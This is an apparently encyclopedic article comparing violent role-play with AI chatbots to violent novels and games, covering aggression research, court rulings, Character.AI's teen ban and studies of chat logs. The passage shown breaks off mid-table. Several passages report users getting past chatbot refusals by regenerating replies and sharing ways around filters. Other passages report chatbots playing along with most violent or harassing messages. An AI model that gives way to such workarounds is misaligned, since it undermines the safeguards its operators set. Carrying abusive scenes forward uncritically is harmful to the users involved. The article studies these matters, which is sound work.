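# Violent role-play with AI chatbots compared with reading violent fiction

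## How reading a violent scene differs from playing one with a chatbot

In violent role-play with a chatbot, a user and a chatbot take turns writing a fictional scene of violence or abuse, and the user plays a character in it. The chatbot runs on a large language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever a user types. It can voice the other characters and describe the setting. People do this on general-purpose assistants and on platforms built for role-play, such as Character.AI, where users design characters and chat with them. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether violent films and video games make people more aggressive. Violent role-play with chatbots is so new that most of the relevant evidence comes from those older media, and how well that evidence applies depends largely on which of their features role-play shares.

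### One tavern fight in three forms

In a mild example of a violent scene, a farmhand called Tam has lost a week's wages at dice to a carter called Orrin and decides that Orrin cheated. Tam hits him. Orrin falls and stops defending himself, and Tam keeps hitting him.

In a novel, this scene takes a page. The novelist chooses the point of view, perhaps that of the innkeeper's boy on the stairs, and decides when to end the scene. The next chapter opens with Tam's swollen hand and Orrin's wife at the door. A reader can skip the page or close the book but can't change what Tam does.

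In a video game, the player controls Tam with the camera just behind his shoulder. One button throws a punch, another blocks, and a bar above Orrin's head shrinks with each hit. Once the bar is empty, the player can walk out or keep pressing the punch button. The studio has built both options, recorded Orrin's groans and decided whether the town watch turns up.

With a chatbot, the fight might take six turns. The user types that he is Tam, has just seen Orrin palm a die, and grabs him by the collar. The chatbot replies that Orrin smirks, a stool crashes over, and the whole room is watching "you". The user types that he punches Orrin. The chatbot describes Orrin on the floor with his hands up, asking "you" to stop. The user types that he doesn't stop. The chatbot describes two more blows and a silence in the room, then asks what "you" do now. The user could have Tam apologize or pull a knife.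 He could also delete that last reply and have the chatbot write another, in which Orrin gets up and wins.

### The features that differ

| | Novel | Video game | Chatbot role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the hitting | Usually "he" or "she" | The player's character | "You" |
| Who makes the scene | The novelist | The studio; the player picks among its options | User and chatbot, turn by turn |
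| Ending | Fixed | One of a limited set | None until the user stops |
| The victim's answer | The novelist wrote it | The studio recorded it | The chatbot composes it to fit the user's last message |
| Repetition | The same page again | The same level, played differently | A new version each time |
| Framing and aftermath | The novelist plans them | The studio plans them | Nobody plans them |
| Medium | Text | Moving image and sound | Text |
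| Practised movement | None | Buttons, or whole gestures in virtual reality | Typing |

Role-play with a chatbot gives the user choices, as a game does, but like a novel it consists only of text and doesn't have the user physically rehearse violent acts. Bowman, Ahn and Mercer Kollar (2020), in *The Paradox of Interactive Media*, call a medium interactive when the user can alter the form or content of the experience. By that definition, role-play is about as interactive as a medium can be. They also report an argument that players "co-author" a game, because how they play affects both the amount of violence and its meaning. But players choose from what the studio built, while a role-playing user writes half the sentences, possibly including the most violent ones. This makes role-play harder to study than a novel, because researchers can't give every participant the same text.

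Second-person address is the least new item in the table. Some novels use it throughout, as do choose-your-own-adventure books. With a chatbot, however, the user has already typed what "you" did.

The lack of an author in a chatbot scene probably matters more. Bowman and colleagues compare two similarly grim military games. In *Spec Ops: The Line*, the player's character releases white phosphorus on opposing troops, and the player must then walk through the remains, ending at the burned bodies of a mother and her daughter. Some journalists objected to how gruesome this was, but many critics praised the game for its moral seriousness. *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* put the player inside a terrorist cell massacring civilians at an airport, with a choice between shooting and watching. Critics called that level gratuitous, and some pre-release testers refused to play it. The difference lay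 largely in what the designers had built around the killing. Nobody designs what surrounds the violence in a chatbot scene. Whoever created the Orrin character may have given him a backstory, and the company's filters may cut a scene short, but whether Orrin limps into the next scene or simply vanishes depends on what the user types and what the model produces.

The two also differ in quantity, because a novel ends but a chatbot can keep going. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it. Few novelists keep readers for two hours a day indefinitely, although the Character.AI average covers all chats, not only violent ones.

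Typing "I hit him" to a chatbot doesn't teach anyone to throw a punch, because it doesn't practise the movement. But people also threaten and humiliate each other in typed words, and a cruel message to a fictional character differs from one to a former partner mainly in who receives it. If role-play trains anything, the effect would probably appear first in verbal abuse. This is an inference from the form of the activity and still needs testing.

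### Rehearsal, desensitization and catharsis

Three hypotheses compete over what happens once the user closes the chat.

Rehearsal means repeating an act in imagination or play in a way that makes the real act easier or more likely. The person learns a script, a remembered sequence of events and responses for a kind of situation, such as an accusation, a shove, a punch, and then continuing to fight. If the hypothesis is right, someone who has often played Tam should behave more aggressively afterwards, especially in situations that resemble the tavern scene. He should also behave more aggressively than someone who read the same fight, because he chose the act and found the words for it.

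Desensitization is a weakening of emotional or bodily reactions to violence after repeated exposure. A desensitized person would feel less distress at the sight of an injury and have a steadier pulse. This could affect behaviour indirectly, because someone who feels less may be slower to help a victim or less restrained when angry. Desensitization does not require making choices in the story, so a devoted reader of violent thrillers could also become desensitized. Chatbot role-play would differ only in exposing the user to much more violence, or in having a victim who begs in response to the user's own words.

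Catharsis is the claimed reduction of anger or aggressive urges by expressing them safely. If this happens in role-play, the user should come away calmer and less aggressive, with the largest drop among people who started out angry. A fair test needs a comparison group that only waits, since anger also fades by itself.

Rehearsal and desensitization can both increase aggression, so researchers cannot distinguish them by measuring aggression alone. They also have to measure something like heart rate or sympathy for the victim.

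### Aggression, violence and the size of an effect

Aggression is behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid it, such as a remark meant to hurt. Violence is its severe physical form, such as a real beating. Public-health researchers define violence more broadly. The definition that Bowman and colleagues use counts threatened force as violence and includes psychological harm among its results, so it would cover much of the coercion that abusive role-play depicts.

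Experiments on media mostly measure mild forms of aggression, because ethics boards would not let researchers provoke serious violence. Participants set the volume of a noise blast for an opponent, or decide how much hot sauce a stranger must eat. Two numbers express the size of an effect. The first, *d*, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average. The second, *r*, is a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other.

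Suppose 100 people play the tavern fight with a chatbot and 100 read it, and each then picks a noise level from 1 to 10 for a stranger to hear. The players average 5.4 and the readers 5.0, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. The effect size is *d* = 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. For groups of equal size, the correlation is *r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4), or about 0.10 here. Its square is 0.01, so whether a person played or read accounts for 1% of the variation in loudness. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen player will have picked a louder noise than a randomly chosen reader about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

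Effects in this field are usually about that size. Bowman and colleagues report that almost no studies of interactive violence explain more than 4% of the variation in aggression, an *r* of 0.2. The result depends a good deal on how aggression is measured. In one meta-analysis they discuss (a study that pools the results of others), the link between media violence and aggression was *r* = 0.25 with ad hoc reports of aggression and 0.08 with observed behaviour. For violent crime it was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.16, so the true figure could easily be zero. A louder noise blast is therefore poor evidence about assaults. A tiny average shift across millions of users could still include some serious cases, but the average alone cannot show whether it does.

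### Two theories of how media violence works

The General Aggression Model is a theory that violent media increase aggression through thoughts, feelings and arousal, and over time through learned scripts. The psychologists Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman set out its standard form in their 2002 review, *Human Aggression*. In each episode, a person's traits (temperament, beliefs, habits) and situation (an insult, a hot room, a violent game) prompt hostile thoughts, anger or a faster pulse. The person then interprets what is happening, often instantly, and acts on impulse or after reflection. The other party's reaction influences the next episode. On this account, someone who has just role-played a violent scene with a chatbot and gets jostled in a queue is more likely to think it was deliberate and snap. Each episode is also a learning trial in this theory, so repetition makes aggressive scripts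 easier to recall and can eventually change the person's personality. In 2012, Christopher Ferguson and Dominic Dyck urged the field to abandon the model, partly because in their view it assumes that the mind processes fictional violence much like real violence.

In 2008, Ferguson and colleagues had proposed a rival, the catalyst model. In this model, genetic disposition and upbringing, particularly violence in the family, produce a violence-prone personality. Stress, such as a separation or a lost job, then acts as the catalyst for a violent act by such a person. Media can act only as a "stylistic catalyst", shaping how the person attacks without creating the wish to. On this view, a man who role-plays tavern beatings and later beats someone would have done so without the role-play, though he might copy a detail from it. If the model is right, any correlation between violent media and violence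 will also shrink towards zero once researchers take family history and personality into account.

An experiment could test the General Aggression Model against the catalyst model by randomly assigning people to play a fight or read it, so that dispositions even out across the two groups. The General Aggression Model allows for a difference in aggression afterwards, and predicts one if choosing the violent act strengthens hostile thoughts or scripts. The catalyst model gives no reason to expect a difference. But the experiment can only measure mild aggression, such as giving someone a blast of noise, and the catalyst model is about serious violence, so its defenders could dismiss the result. Elson and Ferguson, in *Twenty-Five Years of Research on Violence in Digital Games and Aggression*, judged the evidence that violent games affect aggression "at best, mixed", though Ferguson is a party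 to the dispute.

### Interactivity in court and in company rules

Courts and companies have had to take a position on this difference before psychologists have settled it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a California law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. The law covered games in which "the range of options available to a player" included killing, maiming, dismembering or sexually assaulting the image of a human being. California argued that games pose a special problem because the player takes part in the violence and determines its outcome.

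Seven of the nine justices voted against the law, five of them in an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia. He wrote that determining the outcome was "nothing new", because young readers had been doing it in choose-your-own-adventure books since at least 1969. He considered taking part "more a matter of degree than of kind", because good literature already makes readers feel a character's joys and sufferings as their own. He harshly criticized the evidence, much of which was Anderson's. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" with a "d" than with an "r". Anderson had also testified in a similar case that violent games and violent television had effects of about the same size, which counts against the view that playing is worse than watching.

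Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law only because he found its wording too vague. He thought the majority was far too sure of its view on interactivity. He compared someone reading the scene in *Crime and Punishment* where Raskolnikov kills the old pawnbroker with an axe to a player whose avatar has the player's own face. The player must decide whether to kill, mimes the swing, hears the blow land and feels the blood. Alito wrote that the two experiences would not be the same for most people. Scalia conceded in a footnote that playing differs in kind from reading, though not in a way that affects free-speech protection. The ruling therefore settles a constitutional question without deciding whether playing and reading differ psychologically.

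Justice Alito compared someone reading the axe murder in Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment* with a video-game player who decides to kill the victim, swings the axe, and sees and hears the result. Typed role-play keeps the decision but removes the sights, sounds and physical movement. The chatbot user is therefore close to the reader if sensory vividness is what matters in Alito's comparison, and close to the player if deciding is. Alito also remarked that print can never offer nearly as many choices as a game, but a chatbot offers more choices than most games using only text.

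Character.AI made a similar distinction for users under 18. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company announced it would end their access to "open-ended" chat with its characters by 25 November, limit them to two hours a day in the meantime, and introduce a new system for checking ages. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* describes the replacement, Stories, in which the user picks two or three characters and a genre, writes or generates a premise, and then chooses a path at each fork. Teenagers can still make choices in a story but can no longer chat freely with the characters, which makes the format much like a choose-your-own-adventure book. Meta went further in early 2026, when it announced that it would withdraw AI characters from teenagers until a revised version was ready, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts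 down AI character access for minors*.

These are company policies, not laws. Character.AI adopted its ban under pressure from lawsuits over harm to children, including suicides, and did not base it on any finding about violent fiction. In Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*, researchers who analysed 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's online community argue that the ban also stopped creative work. One teenager had written a three-book saga through chats with characters.

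The company may soon change hands. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) announced on 12 October 2026 that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy, and that the platform would stay up for now but close if no workable bid came in. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), dated 2 December, names Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for the platform and Disney as the buyer of a $20 million technology licence. The platform bid is worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. A judge must still approve both sales. The court had set a hearing for 7 and 8 December, but Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, reports that state attorneys general and the reviewer evaluating the deals' effect on consumer data asked on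 3 December for another seven days. The sale excludes the accounts of under-18s. The company's announcement describes the buyer as committed to the existing safety standards but doesn't mention whether the limit on open-ended chat will stay.

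## What happens in violent role-play with chatbots

Because role-play chats are private, researchers have mostly studied them indirectly, through users' posts, the characters users create and the messages that parents' monitoring software records. These sources all suggest that a sizeable minority of role-play involves violence, but each measures something different, so no single percentage covers them all.

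### How common it is

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, collected 22,374 discussions from a large Reddit forum for Character.AI users, dating from October 2022 to March 2025. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to sort the discussions by theme, and it labelled 1,254 of them (5.6%) as "violence play". The label covers users who want fights that would be unsafe or impossible in real life, and also users who want to dominate a chatbot to feel powerful, so some of these discussions may not involve violence. The tone is often silly. In one example, a chatbot villain looms over the user's character and smirks that she isn't intimidating, and the user turns his blood into dishwasher liquid.

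Ma and colleagues also say violence play makes up 15% of users' motivations, but that figure seems to be mislabelled. Dividing their counts by their percentages gives a base of about 8,360 posts for every theme in the study, including themes that aren't motivations, such as complaints about chatbots' memory, so the 15% is probably a share of all posts that received any label. Violence play accounts for 12.5% of the 10,035 motivation labels, well behind romance, friendship and family life at 30%. The model that labelled the posts may also have applied labels too freely, since in a trial on 400 posts it assigned 134 motivation labels and the researchers assigned 86.

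For *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) gathered the public descriptions of 5.76 million chatbot characters on Character.AI and read two samples of them. They found violence or abuse in 22% of the 1,468 most popular characters and in 12% of 1,000 characters drawn at random. One of the popular characters, a short-tempered boyfriend who yells at and slaps "you", had exchanged more than 23 million messages with users.

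The study's broad definition of violence includes yelling, humiliation, a character who "would die/ kill for you", and jobs such as serial killer. The study describes the language as not overly graphic, and characters are more often violent toward users than users are toward characters. Many of these characters are types found in romance fiction: 8% of the popular sample belong to the mafia or another crime group, and 63% have an intimate relationship with the user. This makes it hard to tell why violence is almost twice as common among popular characters. Users may be looking for violence, or they may be looking for dangerous boyfriends and find violence because it is part of the genre.

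A chatbot character's description doesn't reveal what happens in the chat. A user can discuss homework with a mafia boss, or role-play a massacre with a character described as a shy librarian. Kieserman and colleagues leave open whether violent descriptions reliably produce violent chatbots.

### Figures for children

The most alarming numbers come from Aura, a company that sells monitoring software to parents. According to Aura (2025), children use AI for companionship 42% of the time, and just over a third of those chats turn violent. Axios' *AI companions* (2025) reports that half of the violent conversations include sexual role-play. The Week's *The dark side of how kids are using AI* reports that violence peaks at age 11, when 44% of interactions turn violent.

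News reports differ on what the percentages measure. VICE describes them as shares of children: 42% of minors who use AI do so for companionship or role-play, and 37% of those children engaged in violent scenarios. On that reading, about 16% of young AI users have played out violence with a chatbot (0.42 × 0.37 = 0.155). Aura itself describes shares of use, which a few very active children could push up. Futurism's *Kid Vicious* gives some reason to suspect this, reporting that minors in violent conversations with AI companions wrote over a thousand words a day.

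Futurism and The Week noted that the report was still awaiting peer review and that its publisher profits from worried parents. Aura has since announced a peer-reviewed study with the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. It covers 3,363 American children and teenagers and more than 42,000 "conversation days", meaning everything one child typed into one AI app in a day. A language model coded the text, with human review. According to Aura, young people use AI primarily as a tool, and risks arise particularly in role-play. Peer review is an improvement, but every child in the study came from a family that had installed Aura's app. Such families may be unusually worried about their children, perhaps with good reason.

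Independent surveys confirm that many children use these products. In Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, about a third of the teenagers who had used a companion reported that it had said or done something that made them uncomfortable. The child-protection charity Thorn (2026) surveyed more than 1,000 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that 67% had used a chatbot or companion. Neither figure is specific to violent role-play, so neither can be used to check Aura's 37%.

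### How a scene develops

A role-play scene often begins before the user types anything. Anyone who creates a character on Character.AI must write a greeting, which normally becomes the first message of every new chat. Suppose someone other than the user created Orrin, the carter from the tavern fight, and wrote a greeting in which he accuses "you" of cheating at dice and shoves "you" against the bar. In that chat, Orrin's creator started the violence, not the user or the language model.

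The user, playing Tam, types that he punches Orrin. The software passes the model Orrin's description, the recent chat and the new message, and the model extends this text a few letters or a word at a time. At each step it calculates which continuations are likely and picks one partly at random. After a shove and a punch, a bloody nose or more fighting is more likely than an unrelated conversation, though the company can counteract this through training, hidden instructions or a filter that blocks certain replies.

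A character's description only loosely controls how the chatbot plays it. Kieserman and colleagues made 40 copies of one character and stated its age, 21, in a different part of the description for each group of ten. When asked their age, 39 copies answered correctly and one refused. But when the researchers put conflicting ages in different parts of the description, some copies gave an age that appeared nowhere in it. A creator who describes a character as a coward therefore can't be sure that the character will run away.

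After the chatbot replies, Character.AI users can swipe for a different reply, delete messages or rewrite the chatbot's words. Some of the users quoted by Ma and colleagues take over the chatbot's character entirely when it stalls. One complained about a chatbot that kept "watching" and "observing" when it should have been eating its steak.

The model continues from whatever text the user keeps, including any edits to its earlier replies. If the user changes "Orrin gets up" to "Orrin stays down", the next reply starts with Orrin on the floor, and the model receives no sign that a human wrote those words. Users often describe this as training the chatbot, but the edited text is enough to steer the next reply without any lasting change to the model.

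Regenerating replies can make a rare kind of reply common. Suppose a user wants a character to beg, and one reply in five has him begging. A user who accepts every first reply has a 0.8% chance (0.2³) of getting three begging replies in a row. With up to five tries per turn, the chance of getting at least one begging reply in a turn is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and the chance of getting one in each of three consecutive turns is about 30%. This assumes that the odds stay the same throughout. In practice they would probably rise, because a character who has already begged twice in a scene is more likely to beg again.

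Users can get past refusals in the same way. If a model refuses a request 10% of the time, and each attempt is independent, it will refuse twice in a row only 1% of the time. A user who wants a gentler story can also swipe away the violence. One user in the Reddit study wanted to keep a story suitable for children and asked how to stop the chatbot "going off the rails". Another user suggested telling the chatbot to stop, then deleting the instruction so that the story still looked seamless.

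The finished chat is therefore a poor record of how it came about. It may omit an objection the user made or a refusal the user swiped away. It can also understate how much violence the user saw, which matters for a study of desensitization. Someone who regenerates a beating four times has read five versions of it, but only one remains in the chat.

Scenes don't always escalate. One user had to write a summary every four messages to remind a chatbot that it was "not supposed to be nice" to her character, because it kept losing track of the plot. Another presented a DNA test proving his innocence during an interrogation, but the chatbot still treated him as a suspect. Ma and colleagues treat both as failures to follow the story. The first chatbot became kinder and the second stayed hostile, so losing track of the story doesn't alone push scenes in one direction.

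### Who starts the violence, and how chatbots reply

The most detailed attempt to measure chatbots' replies, *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025), uses screenshots of over 30,000 conversations that users of Character.AI, Replika and similar apps posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The researchers used OpenAI's moderation software to score each message from 0 to 1 for violence, harassment, sexual content and self-harm. In 26.78% of the conversations, at least one message scored above 0.5, which they count as extremely harmful.

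"Harmful" is a strong word for what the software detects. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions that uses categories from the same company, defines violence as content depicting violence, injury or death, graphic or not. A page of *Macbeth* could meet that definition. The 26.78% also includes sexual and insulting messages, so it isn't a rate of violent role-play.

Chu and colleagues next used another language model, GPT-4.1, to sort chatbots' replies to high-scoring user messages into five types: playing along or flirting, scolding or retaliating, politely or humorously refusing, professing ignorance, and giving no coherent answer. Chatbots played along with about 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones. They refused less than 10% of the time in all three categories, but for self-harm messages, polite refusals rose to about 12% and incoherent or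 missing answers to about 27%.

These percentages are rough, because GPT-4.1's labels were right for only 61.3% of the 100 replies that two people checked. The categories also fit fiction badly, since they come from research on how voice assistants respond to sexual harassment. Playing along with harassment is worse than refusing, but playing along in a story can simply mean continuing it. When one user in the study announces that he has murdered the chatbot's entire family, the chatbot continues the scene while condemning the murder, calling him a monster and saying it is very angry.

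The evidence that chatbots follow the user's tone is better, though the effect is modest where the paper gives its size. After a user's first high-scoring message, chatbots' replies scored above their own average. When a user's message scored one point higher for harassment, which is the full range of the scale, the reply scored only 0.116 higher. For sexual content, the reply scored 0.209 higher. Chatbots' average violence scores were slightly lower than users'.

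Chu and colleagues also claim that users "overwhelmingly initiate" harmful dialogue. Their own counts of first violent messages don't support this:

| Position in the screenshot | First violent message from user | First violent message from chatbot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Message 1 | 662 | 623 |
| Message 2 | 395 | 597 |
| Message 3 | 259 | 482 |
| Message 4 | 160 | 207 |
| Total | 1,476 | 1,909 |

Users account for slightly more of the violent content at the first message, and chatbots account for more at every later one. Chatbots produce 56% of the total, which is close to what one would expect by chance because they wrote about 55% of all messages in the collection. Users produce more of the sexual content at the first message, by a wider margin of 674 to 383, but the totals over four messages are nearly equal, at 1,268 for users and 1,262 for chatbots.

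It would also be wrong to conclude that chatbots usually start the violence. The table may count the first violent message in each conversation or the first from each speaker. If it counts one per speaker, a chatbot's entry at message 2 could be a reply to the user's punch at message 1, and the table wouldn't show who started. The screenshots also begin wherever the user cropped them, so "message 1" might be the five-hundredth message of the actual chat, and the violence might go back to a greeting that someone else wrote.

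Users disagree about who is responsible for a chatbot's unwanted replies. In the posts that Kieserman and colleagues read, some blamed the platform's developers, some blamed the character's creator, and some blamed the person in the chat. One response to an aggressive chatbot was to ask what the user had done to make it act that way. Some users reported that chatbots had taken scenes in directions they didn't want, and one posted a screenshot of a chatbot describing sexual coercion, with a warning for other survivors of assault. Far more users complained that chatbots were too tame. Most complaints of both kinds concerned sex, and there is no comparable count for violence.

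### What users choose to post

People post chats that are funny, shocking or broken rather than a random sample. When Chu and colleagues sorted the replies to harmful screenshots into themes, humour was the most prominent, with over a quarter of all topics. People have little reason to screenshot a chatbot that ends a fight sensibly. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection over-represents extreme exchanges, so the 26.78% doesn't apply to role-play in general.

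Some chats are missing because users are too embarrassed to share them. Ma and colleagues labelled 552 posts as about embarrassment, including one from a user who felt that life would be over if anyone they knew saw the chats. Users with the most disturbing scenes may be the least likely to share them. Anonymous posts still have an advantage over surveys, where people may hide such interests from researchers, but no one knows the combined effect of these biases.

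Refusals are especially hard to count from screenshots. Users who regenerate a refusal and post the version they liked make the chatbot look more compliant than it was. Posting refusals to complain about the filter has the opposite effect.

The screenshot study is also limited by the length of its conversations, which have a median of five messages, counting both sides. Excerpts that short can show a chatbot's character returning a punch, but not whether scenes become more brutal over weeks, whether the user gets bored and moves on to romance, or how the user treats anyone afterwards.

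Complete chats would solve part of this, and some users have donated theirs to researchers. In one example from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the user plays an authoritarian parent trying to assert control, and the chatbot plays a rebellious child who keeps defying him. By the standards of the screenshot study, this might count as playing along, even though the chatbot's character resists the user's. A single label for compliance hides whether the victim gives in or fights back, which could matter a good deal for what a user learns from such a scene.

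### Newer models

Companies have since replaced the models shown in the 2022 and 2023 screenshots, so the 60–70% figure shouldn't be applied to today's chatbots. Filters have changed too. Reddit users said Character.AI had become stricter, sometimes cutting off a reply halfway through, and Kieserman and colleagues found them sharing ways around the restrictions. In the other Reddit study, a user who tried to make a character tear off somebody's genitals got no reply, even before the platform became, in the user's view, "family-friendly". These reports show that the limits exist, but not how often they stop a violent scene.

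Recent research on chatbots often leaves out violent fiction or treats it as a side issue. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has a category for chatbots that encourage or help a user to commit physical violence, and its coding rules exclude games, fiction and role-play. The exclusion makes sense for a study of real danger, but it works only if coders can tell whether the user is still playing. One of the study's examples, a chatbot telling a user "You should want blood", could also come from a revenge story. Because of the exclusion, the study's count of violent encouragement can't be used as a count of violence in role-play.

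*Beyond Her* comes closer, because it treats antagonists as a separate type of companion, defined by opposition, provocation and dominance. This distinction is useful for judging newer models. A sudden threat from a supportive friend is probably a malfunction, while a threat from a villain is what the user asked for, but a test that scored only violent content would treat them alike.

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) uses a method that researchers could adapt. It tests eight recent model configurations, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, in scripted five-turn conversations. The user starts with an ordinary request, such as help with code, then becomes frustrated, insulting and finally abusive while the task stays the same. In a smaller set of conversations, the user stays frustrated but never makes personal insults, to test whether the models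 also withdraw from those. The study includes 448 conversations and 2,240 replies.

That abuse is aimed at the assistant itself, outside any story, so the results don't carry over directly to role-play. A model might end a conversation with a user who keeps insulting it but still write Orrin's part in a beating, because the user has made clear that it's fiction. To test role-play, researchers could script the tavern fight in the same way, from an accusation to a beating that continues after Orrin surrenders, and record whether each model carries on, introduces consequences, steers the scene elsewhere or stops. They would need far more than five turns to detect gradual escalation, and they would have to let the simulated user regenerate replies, since a model that refuses at first may comply on the second try.

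## Immersion and presence in text, games and virtual reality

A saved chat can record every blow of a fight without showing how real the fight felt to the user. Some users are probably absorbed in the scene, while others are only half paying attention. If violent role-play affects people afterwards, it would probably affect the absorbed users more.

Researchers who study reading call this kind of involvement transportation, meaning absorption in a story, with attention, feeling and imagery all directed at it. Virtual reality researchers study it as presence, the feeling of actually being in a mediated place or with a mediated person.

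### How readers become absorbed

The best-known experiments on transportation happen to use a violent story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, gave American students a nine-page true account of a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl, Katie, to death at a shopping mall. The students then rated 15 statements about their reading on a seven-point scale, such as whether they had a vivid image of Katie, were affected emotionally, or kept noticing activity in the room. Totals could range from 15 to 105. In a small trial, the murder story averaged 74, compared with 62 for a version in which a clown blowing bubbles gives Katie the giggles.

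The story contains no argument that stabbings are common, but in the largest of three experiments using it, with 274 students, the more absorbed half gave higher estimates of how often people are stabbed to death in the real world. The difference was about *d* = 0.3 (averages of 11.56 and 10.78, with a standard deviation of 2.5). These students also saw the world as less just. Labelling the story as coming from a fiction magazine or a newspaper made no consistent difference, although about a third of the students couldn't correctly recall the label afterwards.

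Green and Brock tested whether people who already think the world is dangerous find a murder story more gripping, using 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded weeks earlier. The students' earlier beliefs didn't predict who became absorbed, though absorption predicted whose beliefs changed. A fourth experiment manipulated absorption directly, using a gentler story about a boy and his dog starving on an ice floe. Students who had to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader were less absorbed than ordinary readers (59 points against 64), and their beliefs about loyalty and friendship moved less towards the story's.

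Green and Brock's explanation is that absorbed readers don't stop to argue with the story. When they asked students to circle anything in the murder story that seemed false, the more absorbed half drew about 4 circles on average and the less absorbed half more than 10. A review by Green and Appel (2024) still lists lower resistance to persuasion among the possible results of transportation. However, none of these experiments measured aggression, and a reader who comes to believe that stabbings are common may avoid the mall without becoming more aggressive.

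Chatbot users have more reasons than readers to stop and find fault. A user who swipes through five replies to find the right one is judging the text rather than following the story, much like the students hunting for hard words. The user who complained that a chatbot kept "observing" when it should have been eating its steak had also found a false note. Unlike a reader, though, a chatbot user can delete a false note and continue with a story that suits them better. Editing could therefore reduce absorption while the user is doing it and increase it afterwards.

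Telling readers that they are a character seems to do little by itself to absorb them in a story. In two of the experiments, Green and Brock told some students to read like an actor preparing for a role. The instructions ended with "You are now Joan Mason!", the name of Katie's older sister. In the first of these experiments, these students rated their effort to become Joan at 50 out of 60, compared with 36 among students who had been asked only to pay attention. Their absorption was only slightly higher, at 74 compared with 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Green and Brock found no effect at all in the larger experiment. The story may already have absorbed most readers about as much as it could. The students also didn't decide what Joan did, as people do for their characters in role-play.

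### What readers do with a story they can't change

The psychologist Richard Gerrig, whose 1993 work Green and Brock built on, described how readers mentally contribute to a story through "participatory responses", such as hoping that a character will escape. One kind, which he called "anomalous replotting", is thinking about what could have changed the outcome. A reader of the murder story might wish that Katie had stayed at home. Green and Brock treat this replotting as part of being absorbed, and one of their 15 statements is about it.

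Someone reading about the tavern fight may therefore be trying to save Orrin throughout, or silently urging Tam to hit him again. This makes the usual contrast between a passive reader and an active player too simple. The reader's wish for another punch doesn't change the story, but a chatbot user with the same wish has to decide whether to type it, and if they do, the next reply will take it into account.

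### Being there, and believing that it is happening

Virtual reality can produce an illusion that even an absorbing book can't. In 2009, the virtual-reality researcher Mel Slater divided presence into two illusions. Place illusion is the sensation of being in the place that the system displays, and plausibility is the illusion that the events there are really happening. People can have both while knowing for certain that they aren't in that place and that the events aren't happening.

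*A Separate Reality*, a 2022 update of this theory, bases place illusion on how people perceive by moving their bodies. In a headset, turning your head reveals more of the virtual room, and bending down may reveal what is under the table. With a book or an ordinary screen, turning your head reveals your own room. People in a headset might also run from a virtual fire, which readers don't do when a novel describes one. By this definition, a text chat can't produce place illusion.

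Plausibility depends on the virtual world responding to what the person does and sometimes addressing them without being prompted, as when a stranger smiles at them. If the world simulates a real situation, it should also match what the person knows about such situations. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* describes an experiment in which a virtual string quartet seemed more plausible when the players occasionally looked at the participant. Strict realism is less important. According to *A Separate Reality*, people using a program to treat fear of heights accepted a whale swimming between tall buildings without comment. But some people in another study objected to a virtual bar because football fans would never drink in a place decorated like that.

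A chatbot can easily meet the first two conditions. Orrin's replies respond to the user's words, and he can accuse "you" of cheating before "you" have done anything. The third is harder to meet when a chatbot's replies no longer fit the plot, but a typed insult from a chatbot can look exactly like one from a person, while the virtual people in headsets often look obviously artificial. *A Separate Reality* also allows for plausibility without place illusion. People on a video call accept that the other person is real and responding to them, without feeling they are in the same room.

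Still, in a role-play scene, software really does answer the user, while the beating is only described. A user could have a strong sense that Orrin is talking back without any sense of a fist hitting his jaw. If so, threats, pleading and humiliation should feel more real in a chat than punches do. That is another reason to look first for effects on verbal abuse, though Slater's theory was developed for virtual reality and has not been tested on typed chat.

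### Giving electric shocks to a virtual woman

One experiment compared a victim people could see with one who communicated through text. It was based on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one version, 65% of the 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite his screams.

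*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) replaced the actor with a computer-generated woman. All 34 participants knew she wasn't real. They sat in a virtual-reality room with a shock machine on the desk, read out words for her to match, and turned up the voltage after each wrong answer. If they hesitated, an experimenter sitting beside them told them it was best to continue but they could stop whenever they wanted.

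Twenty-three participants saw and heard the woman throughout. She showed increasing discomfort, shouted that she wanted to stop, and slumped forward at the second-to-last shock. The other 11 saw her for a few seconds at the start, before a partition closed. After that, her answers appeared as text, and she never protested.

| | Woman seen and heard | Text only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants | 23 | 11 |
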